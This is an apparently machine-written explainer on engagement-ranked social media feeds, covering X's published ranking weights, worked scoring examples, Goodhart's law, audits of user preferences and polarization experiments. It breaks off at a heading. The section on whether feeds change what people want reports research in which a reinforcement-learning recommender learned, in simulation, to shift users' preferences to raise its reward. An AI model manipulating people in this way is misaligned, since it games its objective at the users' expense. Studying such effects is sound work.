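# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems: is a flawed objective locked in?

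## How does a feed choose what to show, and when is its objective locked in?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to view in full. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023). They order posts mainly by predicted engagement, a practice called engagement ranking. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. The oldest alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

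Server logs don't record whether an hour of scrolling was worth it to the user, or whether millions of such hours benefit society. Companies use engagement as a proxy because they can count it. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of 715 X users, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that "engagement is easy to measure." Some writers on AI see these feeds as a machine-learning system with a flawed objective that its owners could change in principle but don't change in practice. Whether that description fits depends on how the ranking works, how it affects people, and what would happen to a company that stopped optimizing for engagement.

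### From newest first to predicted behaviour

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 and soon used software to choose which stories each user saw. By the early 2010s, it ordered stories mostly by machine-learned predictions of clicks, likes and comments. YouTube at first favoured videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded uploaders who used misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to expected watch time, which fixed that problem but was still a measure of engagement. It later added user surveys and other signals. Its managers also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016.

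TikTok, which ByteDance launched outside China in 2017, fills its For You feed largely with videos by strangers, whereas earlier feeds typically started from accounts the user followed. The system learns what to show from how the viewer reacts to each video. Competitors copied the design, and X's main feed, also named For You, now mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers.

### The steps, in order

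X is the easiest case to follow because it published ranking code in 2023 and several times in 2026. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called the 2023 version a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use.

When a user opens the app, the system first narrows the pool of posts. In 2023 Twitter said it drew about 1,500 candidates for each feed from roughly 500 million tweets a day. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code in May, candidates now come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across everybody else's posts. For the search, one neural network converts the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two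 lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Engagement therefore already shapes the feed at this stage, because a post that does not resemble anything the user has reacted to may never reach the ranking model.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or containing muted words.

For each surviving post, a model then estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost it, click, linger, follow the author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. Twitter's engineers, writing for TensorFlow (2019), described a model that used thousands of features of the tweet, its author and the viewer. X says it has since eliminated every hand-designed feature. The model is now a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it uses the user's record of likes,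 replies and shares. Gregor Wiedemann, who studies online communication, points out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that such a model can learn to favour angry posts without anyone writing a rule to favour them, if anger drew engagement in the training data.

A scoring formula then turns the predictions into one number. It is a weighted sum of predicted user actions:

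$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the estimated probability that the user takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that the company sets. Likes and replies have positive weights, while mutes, blocks and reports have negative ones.

After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, lists them in detail. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. An author's first post keeps its full score, and each additional post halves the distance to a floor of 25%, so the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. One little-seen post by a small account can move up to around fifteenth place, which gives it a chance to collect reactions. Another step trades some score for variety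 among the top posts. The system narrows a few thousand candidates to 50 and shows the user 35 of them, plus advertisements.

What the user does with those 35 posts becomes data for the next round, both as recent history that the model takes as input and as training material. Twitter described its 2023 ranking network as continuously trained on interactions to optimize for positive engagement. The system gathers no reactions to posts it did not show. Users' objections can also have only a temporary effect. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok and found that its feed did respond when accounts marked videos "Not Interested", but once the accounts stopped doing so, the unwanted topic came back to dominate many of their feeds.

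### A worked example

In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) gives −74 for negative feedback such as "show less often" and −369 for a report.

This example compares two posts from accounts that a user follows. Post A is a clear, friendly explanation of a new bus timetable. Post B is a claim that people who ride buses have failed in life. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are Twitter's.

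| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Score | | | 0.218 | | 0.554 |

The user is five times as likely to like post A, but post B still scores about two and a half times as high. Almost all of its lead comes from replies, and the formula scores "thank you" and "how dare you" the same. The negative term does lower B's score, and the two posts would tie if the chance of negative feedback on post B rose from 0.4% to about 0.85%. But that depends on annoyed people pressing a button, when many of them would rather argue. If B's author joins the argument, another term raises the score. WeRSM's *X Shares Insights Into Key Factors That Dictate Post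 Reach* gives a weight of 75 to a reply that the author then engages with, so even a 1% chance of one adds 0.75.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer. They are often misread as exchange rates between actions that have already happened, as in the claim, based on X's 2026 weights, that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all, as JOPR explains, so a reply weight 27 times the like weight is weak evidence that Twitter valued replies 27 times as much. Scores are also often mistaken for reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan warns that the gain in audience could be smaller or larger than that, because reach also depends on how users respond.

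### What the later code shows

The 2023 weights are out of date, and they were already changing in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes an early reading of the file that valued a reply at 27 retweets. This was twice the later figure, probably because Twitter edited the file within days. Outsiders also could not confirm that the live service used the published weights, as *Engagement Weight Calculator* notes in its explanation of them. When X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that it did little to help anyone understand the feed. X released the new system's weights in August, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

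With the August weights (like 0.5, repost 1, reply 5, "not interested" −43.2), the same invented probabilities give post A a score of 0.148 and post B a score of 0.167, so the provocation still ranks higher, but only narrowly.

A month earlier, X had changed how it weights replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that draw attention by making people angry (404 Media, *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, 2026). Bier called the change a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase. It applies to original posts between people who follow each other. If post A came from such a friend, its score would rise to 0.298, well above post B's, which would not change. Bier said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, while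 the reporter in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise. Neither remark is a reliable measurement.

X has kept changing the weights. By December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick. If the reply and repost weights stayed where they were in August, post A now wins even without the friendship bonus, by 0.184 to 0.125. X has also built labels for posts designed to draw replies, and a labelled post is meant to get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this feature was fully switched on. These scores are approximate because the models behind the probabilities changed too, but they show that a company can reverse the order of two posts by editing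 a few numbers.

X has moved the other way on viewing time. The 2023 formula apparently had no term for how long a user pauses on a post, which Narayanan welcomed because people stare at many things they would never endorse. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October Elon Musk, X's owner, outlined models that would better predict viewing time and which posts users read to the end. X had not explained how much influence these predictions would have.

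### Selection without a formula

Even if a company deleted every engagement term from its formula, its feed would probably gradually return to optimizing for engagement because of how companies decide which changes to keep.

The standard tool is the A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product on live users. A team shows a change, such as a new model, a larger thumbnail or an extra notification, to a random slice of users and compares them with the rest after some days or weeks. If the team's target is time spent or daily visits, it keeps the changes that raise that number and drops the others. Small gains accumulate, so a hundred hypothetical changes that each add 0.2% to time spent would compound to about 22%. The product can become more compulsive even if no engineer wanted that, because each change may have had a sensible purpose and the team would still have kept the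 ones that held people longest.

As far as outsiders can tell, companies choose the weights in this way too. The penalty for "not interested" in X's code went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. It grew by exactly 10% each time, which looks more like someone adjusting the weight and checking the metrics than working from a theory of what users value.

A ranked feed easily passes such a test. In an experiment on X that Nature Asia (2026) summarized, users assigned to the ranked feed engaged more with the platform than those assigned to the chronological one. A company that judged the two feeds by engagement would pick the ranked one, regardless of its other effects on people. A two-week test can detect a rise in clicks, but to detect whether people tire of the product and leave a year later, the company has to keep a comparison group running that long.

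A feed's objective is therefore set in at least three places: the weights, the list of predicted actions, and the metric managers use to judge success. Changing the weights doesn't necessarily change that metric.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable target that someone optimizes in place of the thing they actually want. Engagement is one, and so are school exam results. The usual worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

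A toy model shows why. Suppose a post's engagement is $E = V + R$, where $V$ is its value to the reader and $R$ is its power to provoke, and the two vary independently with the same bell-shaped spread around zero. Posts with engagement $e$ then have an average value of $e/2$, and provocation accounts for the other half. A ranker that picks the posts with the most engagement therefore gets posts that are, on average, both unusually valuable and unusually provocative, and stricter selection increases both. This happens even if nobody games the ranking. Once authors notice that provocation is easier to produce than value, they supply more of it, and value's share of engagement shrinks.

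In the toy model, readers get more value from the engagement ranking than from a random order, which critics tend to overlook. A flawed proxy can therefore be better than none. Whether a real feed is beneficial overall depends on how strongly value and engagement are correlated, and on how much damage the provocation does.

### Four tests of entrenchment

An objective is entrenched, or locked in, when its controllers know it is flawed and could change it, but it persists because others have adapted to it and changing it has become difficult. Bad objectives can also survive through ignorance or a lack of alternatives, which this definition excludes. The definition has four conditions, and each can be checked against evidence.

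1. The people in charge know about the flaw. Internal research or sworn testimony can establish this. Outside criticism alone cannot.
2. Someone has the power to fix it. X's edits show that control over weights is real. Control over the success measure is less clear, since a manager who would lose their job for lowering revenue has less power than the organization chart suggests.
3. Attempts to fix it fail, get undone or stay marginal.
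4. The cost of change has grown because others adapted, such as advertisers who buy attention, creators who learned what spreads, and users whose friends are all in one place.

The last condition matters most because it distinguishes lock-in from ordinary self-interest. Keeping a harmful product because it makes money isn't enough to count as lock-in. Dropping the product must also have become harder than it once was because other people have adjusted to it.

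The claim that a feed's objective is locked in becomes impossible to refute if every reform counts as mere tuning. A fair standard is that the objective has changed when a company accepts a lasting loss of engagement for the sake of something else. By that standard, X's new weights are little evidence either way so far, because nobody outside the company knows how much engagement, if any, it gave up by adopting them.

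Feeds may be easier to change than their owners have claimed, which is one reason to doubt lock-in. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) note that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. It then agreed to a set of new features for teenagers when nearly all the US states' attorneys general confronted it. DiResta and Kramer suggest that "this stuff is far more plastic" than people thought. That may be right, but the change took combined legal pressure from most US states, so it is hardly evidence that changing course was easy.

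Two rival explanations don't involve lock-in. The first is that users want these feeds. Twitter's engineers reported in 2019 that both metrics and surveys showed people were more satisfied with a ranked timeline, and that ranking brought them back more often. The return visits are weak evidence because they are the measure in dispute, but the surveys don't have that problem. There is also evidence that people often engage with what they dislike, including the Stanford study's finding that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to gain prominence. The second explanation is that the harms are small. If so, the flaw is real but minor, and a company can reasonably refuse to give up a lot for a slight improvement.

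These explanations lead to different predictions. If users want the feed, most should stay with it even when they would lose nothing by leaving. If the harms are small, people who give it up for a few weeks in a randomized trial should fare about as well as those who keep using it. If the objective is locked in, some users would leave only if their friends left too, and companies would shelve changes that turned out better for people in the companies' own tests.

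## How far does engagement depart from what users want?

Writers on AI risk often describe social media feeds as misaligned, meaning that they optimize for something other than what people want from them. The best-known version of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argued that the way to maximize clicks is to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, rather than simply to show them what they like. He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards the extremes, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

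In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the usual way of building AI as giving a system a fixed objective to optimize, and warns that people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly. A feed that optimizes clicks fits that description whether or not it changes its users. That feeds do change their users is a much stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) tries to work out what aligning a recommender would involve. The team included academics and employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They compiled a list of values from earlier work on AI ethics and well-being, then asked about 40 people from companies, universities and charities to rate them. Many of the values conflict. A site that lets people say anything may leave others feeling threatened, and a user who seems to have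 an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos. Stray and colleagues also noted that a company told to stop optimizing for engagement would still need to know what to optimize for instead.

More recent writing on AI risk uses "lock-in" for any state of the world, usually a bad one, that stays fixed for a long time. The worry is that a feed helps a harmful ideology last by showing people more of what they already engage with and hiding criticism of it. That would lock in beliefs, but a feed's objective could be entrenched even if nobody's beliefs were. The argument so far rests largely on a thought experiment, and its proponents concede that the evidence linking recommenders to polarization is inconclusive.

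### Objections to calling feeds misaligned

Vendrov and Nixon wrote an essay calling for better-aligned recommenders, such as one that filters out text likely to make the user angry. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender found this talk of alignment puzzling, and replied that nobody had said how to measure it, so he or she couldn't tell whether anyone was making progress. The engineer argued that Netflix's system was already aligned in a basic sense, because people would certainly prefer its suggestions to random ones. The engineer added that asking users for guidance didn't work well, because few of them rate anything and most ignore customization settings. And if recommendations based on what people say they want made more of them cancel, the engineer thought it was unclear what anyone should conclude.

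Beating random suggestions is a very low standard. Someone in the same discussion proposed a slightly higher one, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. Researchers have made some progress on measuring value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated value as a hidden quantity that a statistical model can infer from observable signals, and ran their method on millions of Twitter users. The designer still has to decide what counts as value before the model can infer it. The method is also limited because it estimates whether a user values a post but not how much, as Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) point out in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*.

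It also seems odd to call an AI system misaligned when it does what its owner asked. If a company wants engagement and its ranking model delivers it, the conflict is between the company and the public, and companies had such conflicts long before AI. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, agrees that these systems perform as designed, but calls them "functionally" misaligned because they optimize for quick reactions, which are easy to predict, rather than for what people want on reflection.

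The objection seems right about the ranking model, and feeds are poor evidence that AI systems disobey instructions. But it doesn't resolve the question of lock-in, which is about why the company keeps the objective. It also assumes that the company is getting what it wants, when a company that sincerely wanted happy users could end up with much the same feed.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how engagement can depart from what users want. It begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The company in the paper's model is like this host. It cares only about the user's welfare, but it can observe only how long people stay.

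The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count towards welfare. A visit works as follows.

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, using an accurate estimate of what the whole visit will be worth.
2. Each item has an average value of $v$ to the reflective self and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
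3. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability $p$ it finds an item tempting and moves straight on to the next. The reflective self can close the app only when this doesn't happen.

The user therefore wants the first part of the visit, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and is stuck in the second part, which lasts $p/(1-p)$ items. If the user opens the app at all, the expected length $T$ and net value $S$ of a visit are

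$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Temptation makes the visit longer and less valuable. The table applies the formulas to three invented feeds, with $W$ set to 1.

| Feed | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

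The second and third feeds both hold the user for 14 items, so a company running an A/B test on session length would rate both changes equally, even though a visit to one is worth seven times as much as a visit to the other. If the company kept making the original feed more tempting, visits would peak at 15 items and be worth nothing to the user at that length. With any more temptation, the reflective self would stop opening the app, so the company would see engagement climb steadily until the user quit.

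Engagement and welfare rise together when the changes that hold people longer also make the content better. They can also rise together at first and then diverge. Suppose more tempting items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that $v$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in $p$. As $p$ increases from its level in the original feed, welfare rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when visits last 11 items. A company that maximized engagement would keep raising $p$ until visits lasted about 18.6 items, where welfare is zero.

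Kleinberg and colleagues show that this can happen, but a theoretical model can't establish how often it does. Their model also assumes that the reflective self foresees how long it will be stuck, so it never opens an app that would leave it worse off on average. This assumption is favorable to companies, because real people may misjudge how long they will be stuck, and a visit could then leave them worse off than not opening the app. Experiments on self-control can test whether people misjudge this.

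### How much engagement would a better objective cost?

In the two-selves example, going from the most engaging version of the feed back to the original would shorten visits by a third, from 15 items to 10. Besbes and colleagues describe a different fault, which a platform could fix with almost no loss of engagement.

In a model by Besbes and colleagues, a recommender offers two items at each visit, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items moderately please everyone, while niche items delight a small share of users and mildly put off the rest. Engagement measures only whether the user picks something, not how much they get out of it. Besbes and colleagues proved that if fans of niche items are rare enough, showing only popular items forever maximizes engagement, even though this never reveals who the fans are. Their alternative policy starts by offering one item of each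 type and switches to two popular items if the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan.

How much engagement a company loses under this policy depends on how much it values future visits. A company that cares only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of its engagement and raise average utility by 29.3%. If it gave each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, it would lose only 0.12% of its engagement and raise average utility by 53.4%.

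That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the entire gain goes to the rare fans. Everyone else gets slightly worse suggestions until the system learns their tastes. The 53.4% also depends on an extreme assumption by Besbes and colleagues: if one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 times as much to that fan as a popular one. The general point holds without this assumption, since showing only popular items still greatly reduced users' utility for a tiny gain in engagement when the researchers simulated other distributions of tastes.

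A proxy can also go wrong because the designers leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives an example where the designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and quality in the objective. The user's attention is limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. As the system optimizes, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

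A patient company has little reason to refuse a fix that reduces engagement by 0.12%, so if nobody adopted it, ignorance would be a more likely explanation than lock-in. But a company might knowingly refuse a fix that reduced its viewing time by a third.

### The audit of Twitter

The most direct evidence on whether a real feed gives users what they want comes from a February 2023 audit of Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while covering the page so they couldn't read the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the first ten tweets that a chronological feed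 would have shown. They excluded advertisements.

Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also reported its slant, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it affected their feelings about each side. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them, but any anger in the ranked feed beyond that in the chronological feed has to come from Twitter's selection of tweets.

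The table gives the ranked feed's average difference from the chronological feed in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
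| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row shows users' preferences most directly, and they were mixed. Participants liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the ranking did better with everything else. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so it did better on the company's metrics even though users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets.

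Milli and colleagues also scored the roughly 20 tweets shown to each participant by whether the participant wanted to see more like them ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"), and built an alternative feed from the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

The improvement was rather one-sided, though. The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. So participants had mostly removed political content that was unwelcome to them. A variation that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets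 from their own side. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. With millions of tweets to choose from, users might have accepted civil ones from the other side.

The audit has other limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They rated every tweet, though they would normally scroll past many. Twitter's ranking had already influenced the chronological feed used as a baseline, by affecting whom people followed and what authors wrote, so the audit may understate the ranking's total effect. On the other hand, it measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Independent work supports the central finding. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, also found that the ranking amplified emotional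 and toxic tweets.

The Stanford study of 715 X users gives a bleaker picture, but it measured something different, which was how well posts matched users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed Americans in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings of the values to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted were slightly opposed to the users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a very slight match for Republicans.

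Likes and reposts reflected people's values much better than replies did. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for likes and reposts, but were close to zero for replies, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Because Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies so much weight, Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the system then shows them more posts like them. They didn't test this explanation causally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. People's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read, because someone who cares deeply about nature may well want to read about people destroying it. Direct questions about particular posts, as in the Twitter audit, are probably a better measure of what people want in a feed.

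### Is what people say a better guide than what they do?

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys because survey answers often predict behaviour badly, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A Netflix customer who asks for uplifting documentaries and then watches crime shows may simply prefer crime shows.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both. Another 6,488 people then each received one recommendation, which was either the article the models predicted they would most actually want to read, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. The system based on ideal preferences was more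 likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

When the "actual" and "ideal" systems recommended different articles, 52% of people chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one. After reading their article, people with the "actual" recommendation said they enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). Those with the "ideal" one felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). The "ideal" group was also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service and was slightly more inclined to use it again.

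This is decent evidence that clicks don't capture something users care about, and some evidence that serving it could be profitable. But no participants paid or had the chance to come back. People may also say that financial advice made them better off because that sounds like the right answer. Enjoyment is also part of welfare, so it's not obvious that the "ideal" group was better off overall.

People also mean different things by an ideal feed. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, most American users say they want more accurate, nuanced and friendly content, which doesn't typically go viral. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults clearly distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should prioritize, but that their answers partly reflected concerns about what other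 people should see. A person can want the public to read more careful reporting without always wanting to read it themselves. Companies already misread clicks, and they would also misread these answers if they took them as personal requests.

Feeds built on stated values look very different from existing ones. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let people re-rank their X feeds by setting sliders for the same 19 values. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking, with an average correlation of 0.06. But participants recognized the feed that reflected their settings only 72.6% of the time when they had used one slider, and 61.5% when they had used several. Both rates are better than chance, but they suggest that many people wouldn't notice much difference. In Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026),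 Epstein warned that such a tool could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes, the drawback the Twitter audit found.

Personalized ranking can still benefit users. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, both kinds of personalized recommendation beat random articles on every measure, including whether people felt better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalized rankings with a uniform list of bestsellers. Personalization produced substantial welfare gains, though some people gained much more than others. This is encouraging for recommenders generally, but it may not carry over to video feeds, because people probably think harder before buying something than before watching the next video.

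Behaviour seems a reasonable guide to which topics and authors interest someone, but a poor one when people react to things they dislike, as with political tweets and angry replies. Surveys help most in those cases, but companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they have much less data for predicting what a user would say about a new post. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving stated preferences more weight alongside engagement rather than replacing engagement. That leaves open how many users such a feed would keep.

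### Do feeds change what people want?

Both standards assume that users' preferences exist independently of the feed. If the feed changes those preferences, as Russell argued, a user might be satisfied only because the system made them easier to please.

An algorithm can benefit from changing people only if its training rewards later results. A model trained to pick the post someone is most likely to click now isn't rewarded for giving up a click today to make that person more predictable next month. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize its reward over a sequence of actions, can reward that tradeoff. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) demonstrates this in a simulation, where a standard learning algorithm learned to increase its reward by shifting the content preferences of simulated users. Companies also use reinforcement learning on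 real people; Facebook, for example, has experimented with it for notifications. A/B testing could have a similar effect without any planning by the model, if versions of a feed that changed people also happened to bring them back more often.

Russell later worked on the problem with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would shift users' preferences, and to penalize it for moving them outside a range that the designers consider safe. In simulations, the penalized systems stayed much closer to that range. The team hadn't yet applied the method to data from real users, which would be difficult because researchers can check predictions about behaviour but have no direct record of anyone's preferences. CITRIS, a University of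 California institute, therefore overstated the result when it announced that the team had shown certain recommenders trying to manipulate users.

Evidence from deployed systems is much harder to interpret. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites research in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to over time, and research in which they led individuals to explore more. When someone's listening narrows, their tastes may have narrowed, or they may just be choosing from a narrower selection.

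A field experiment shows how easily a change in users' feeds can be mistaken for a change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good and tested on a random share of its users. Their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The data suggested that this was because the recommender had learned from their behavior during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, rather than because their tastes had changed. To find out whether their tastes had changed, researchers would have to give users who did and didn't get the campaign the same feed afterwards and compare their choices.

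## Does engagement ranking change political attitudes and what people know?

People who blame social media for political hostility usually make three claims at once: that ranking shows people more hostile political content, that seeing it changes their attitudes, and that it changes a whole society over the years. The first claim has the most support. The audit of Twitter found more partisan and hostile tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But this exposure may not change attitudes, since readers might dismiss the tweets or already be as hostile as the tweets could make them.

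Researchers can test the claims about exposure and attitudes by changing the feeds of some randomly chosen volunteers and not others. They can't change the feeds of everyone else in the country. Let $Y(a,b)$ be a person's average hostility to the other party when their own feed is $a$ and everyone else's is $b$, with $E$ for engagement ranking and $C$ for a chronological feed. The total effect of engagement ranking is then

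$$Y(E,E) - Y(C,C) = [Y(E,E) - Y(C,E)] + [Y(C,E) - Y(C,C)].$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of a person's own feed, which is all that an ordinary experiment measures. The right-hand bracket is the effect of other people's feeds, including what friends repeat in conversation and what politicians and journalists publish once they learn what spreads. Milli and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects. Both groups of volunteers live in the same society, so these effects cancel out when the groups are compared. A short experiment also misses any effect of a person's own feed that takes years to build up.

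### Turning the ranking off

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform over three months.

The chronological group spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than the comparison group. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw uncivil language less often, and saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

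None of this significantly changed either of the attitudes the researchers measured: issue polarization, which is how far apart people are on policy, and affective polarization, which is how much more they dislike the other party's supporters than their own.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea of the echo chamber. The researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more content from the other side and less incivility, but their attitudes did not change measurably on any of the eight measures specified in advance.

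These large, careful studies are good evidence against a big short-term effect of a person's own Facebook feed. However, the participants had already used ranked feeds for years. The results also depend on how Facebook was ranking posts in late 2020, which turned out to be unusual.

### Facebook's emergency measures

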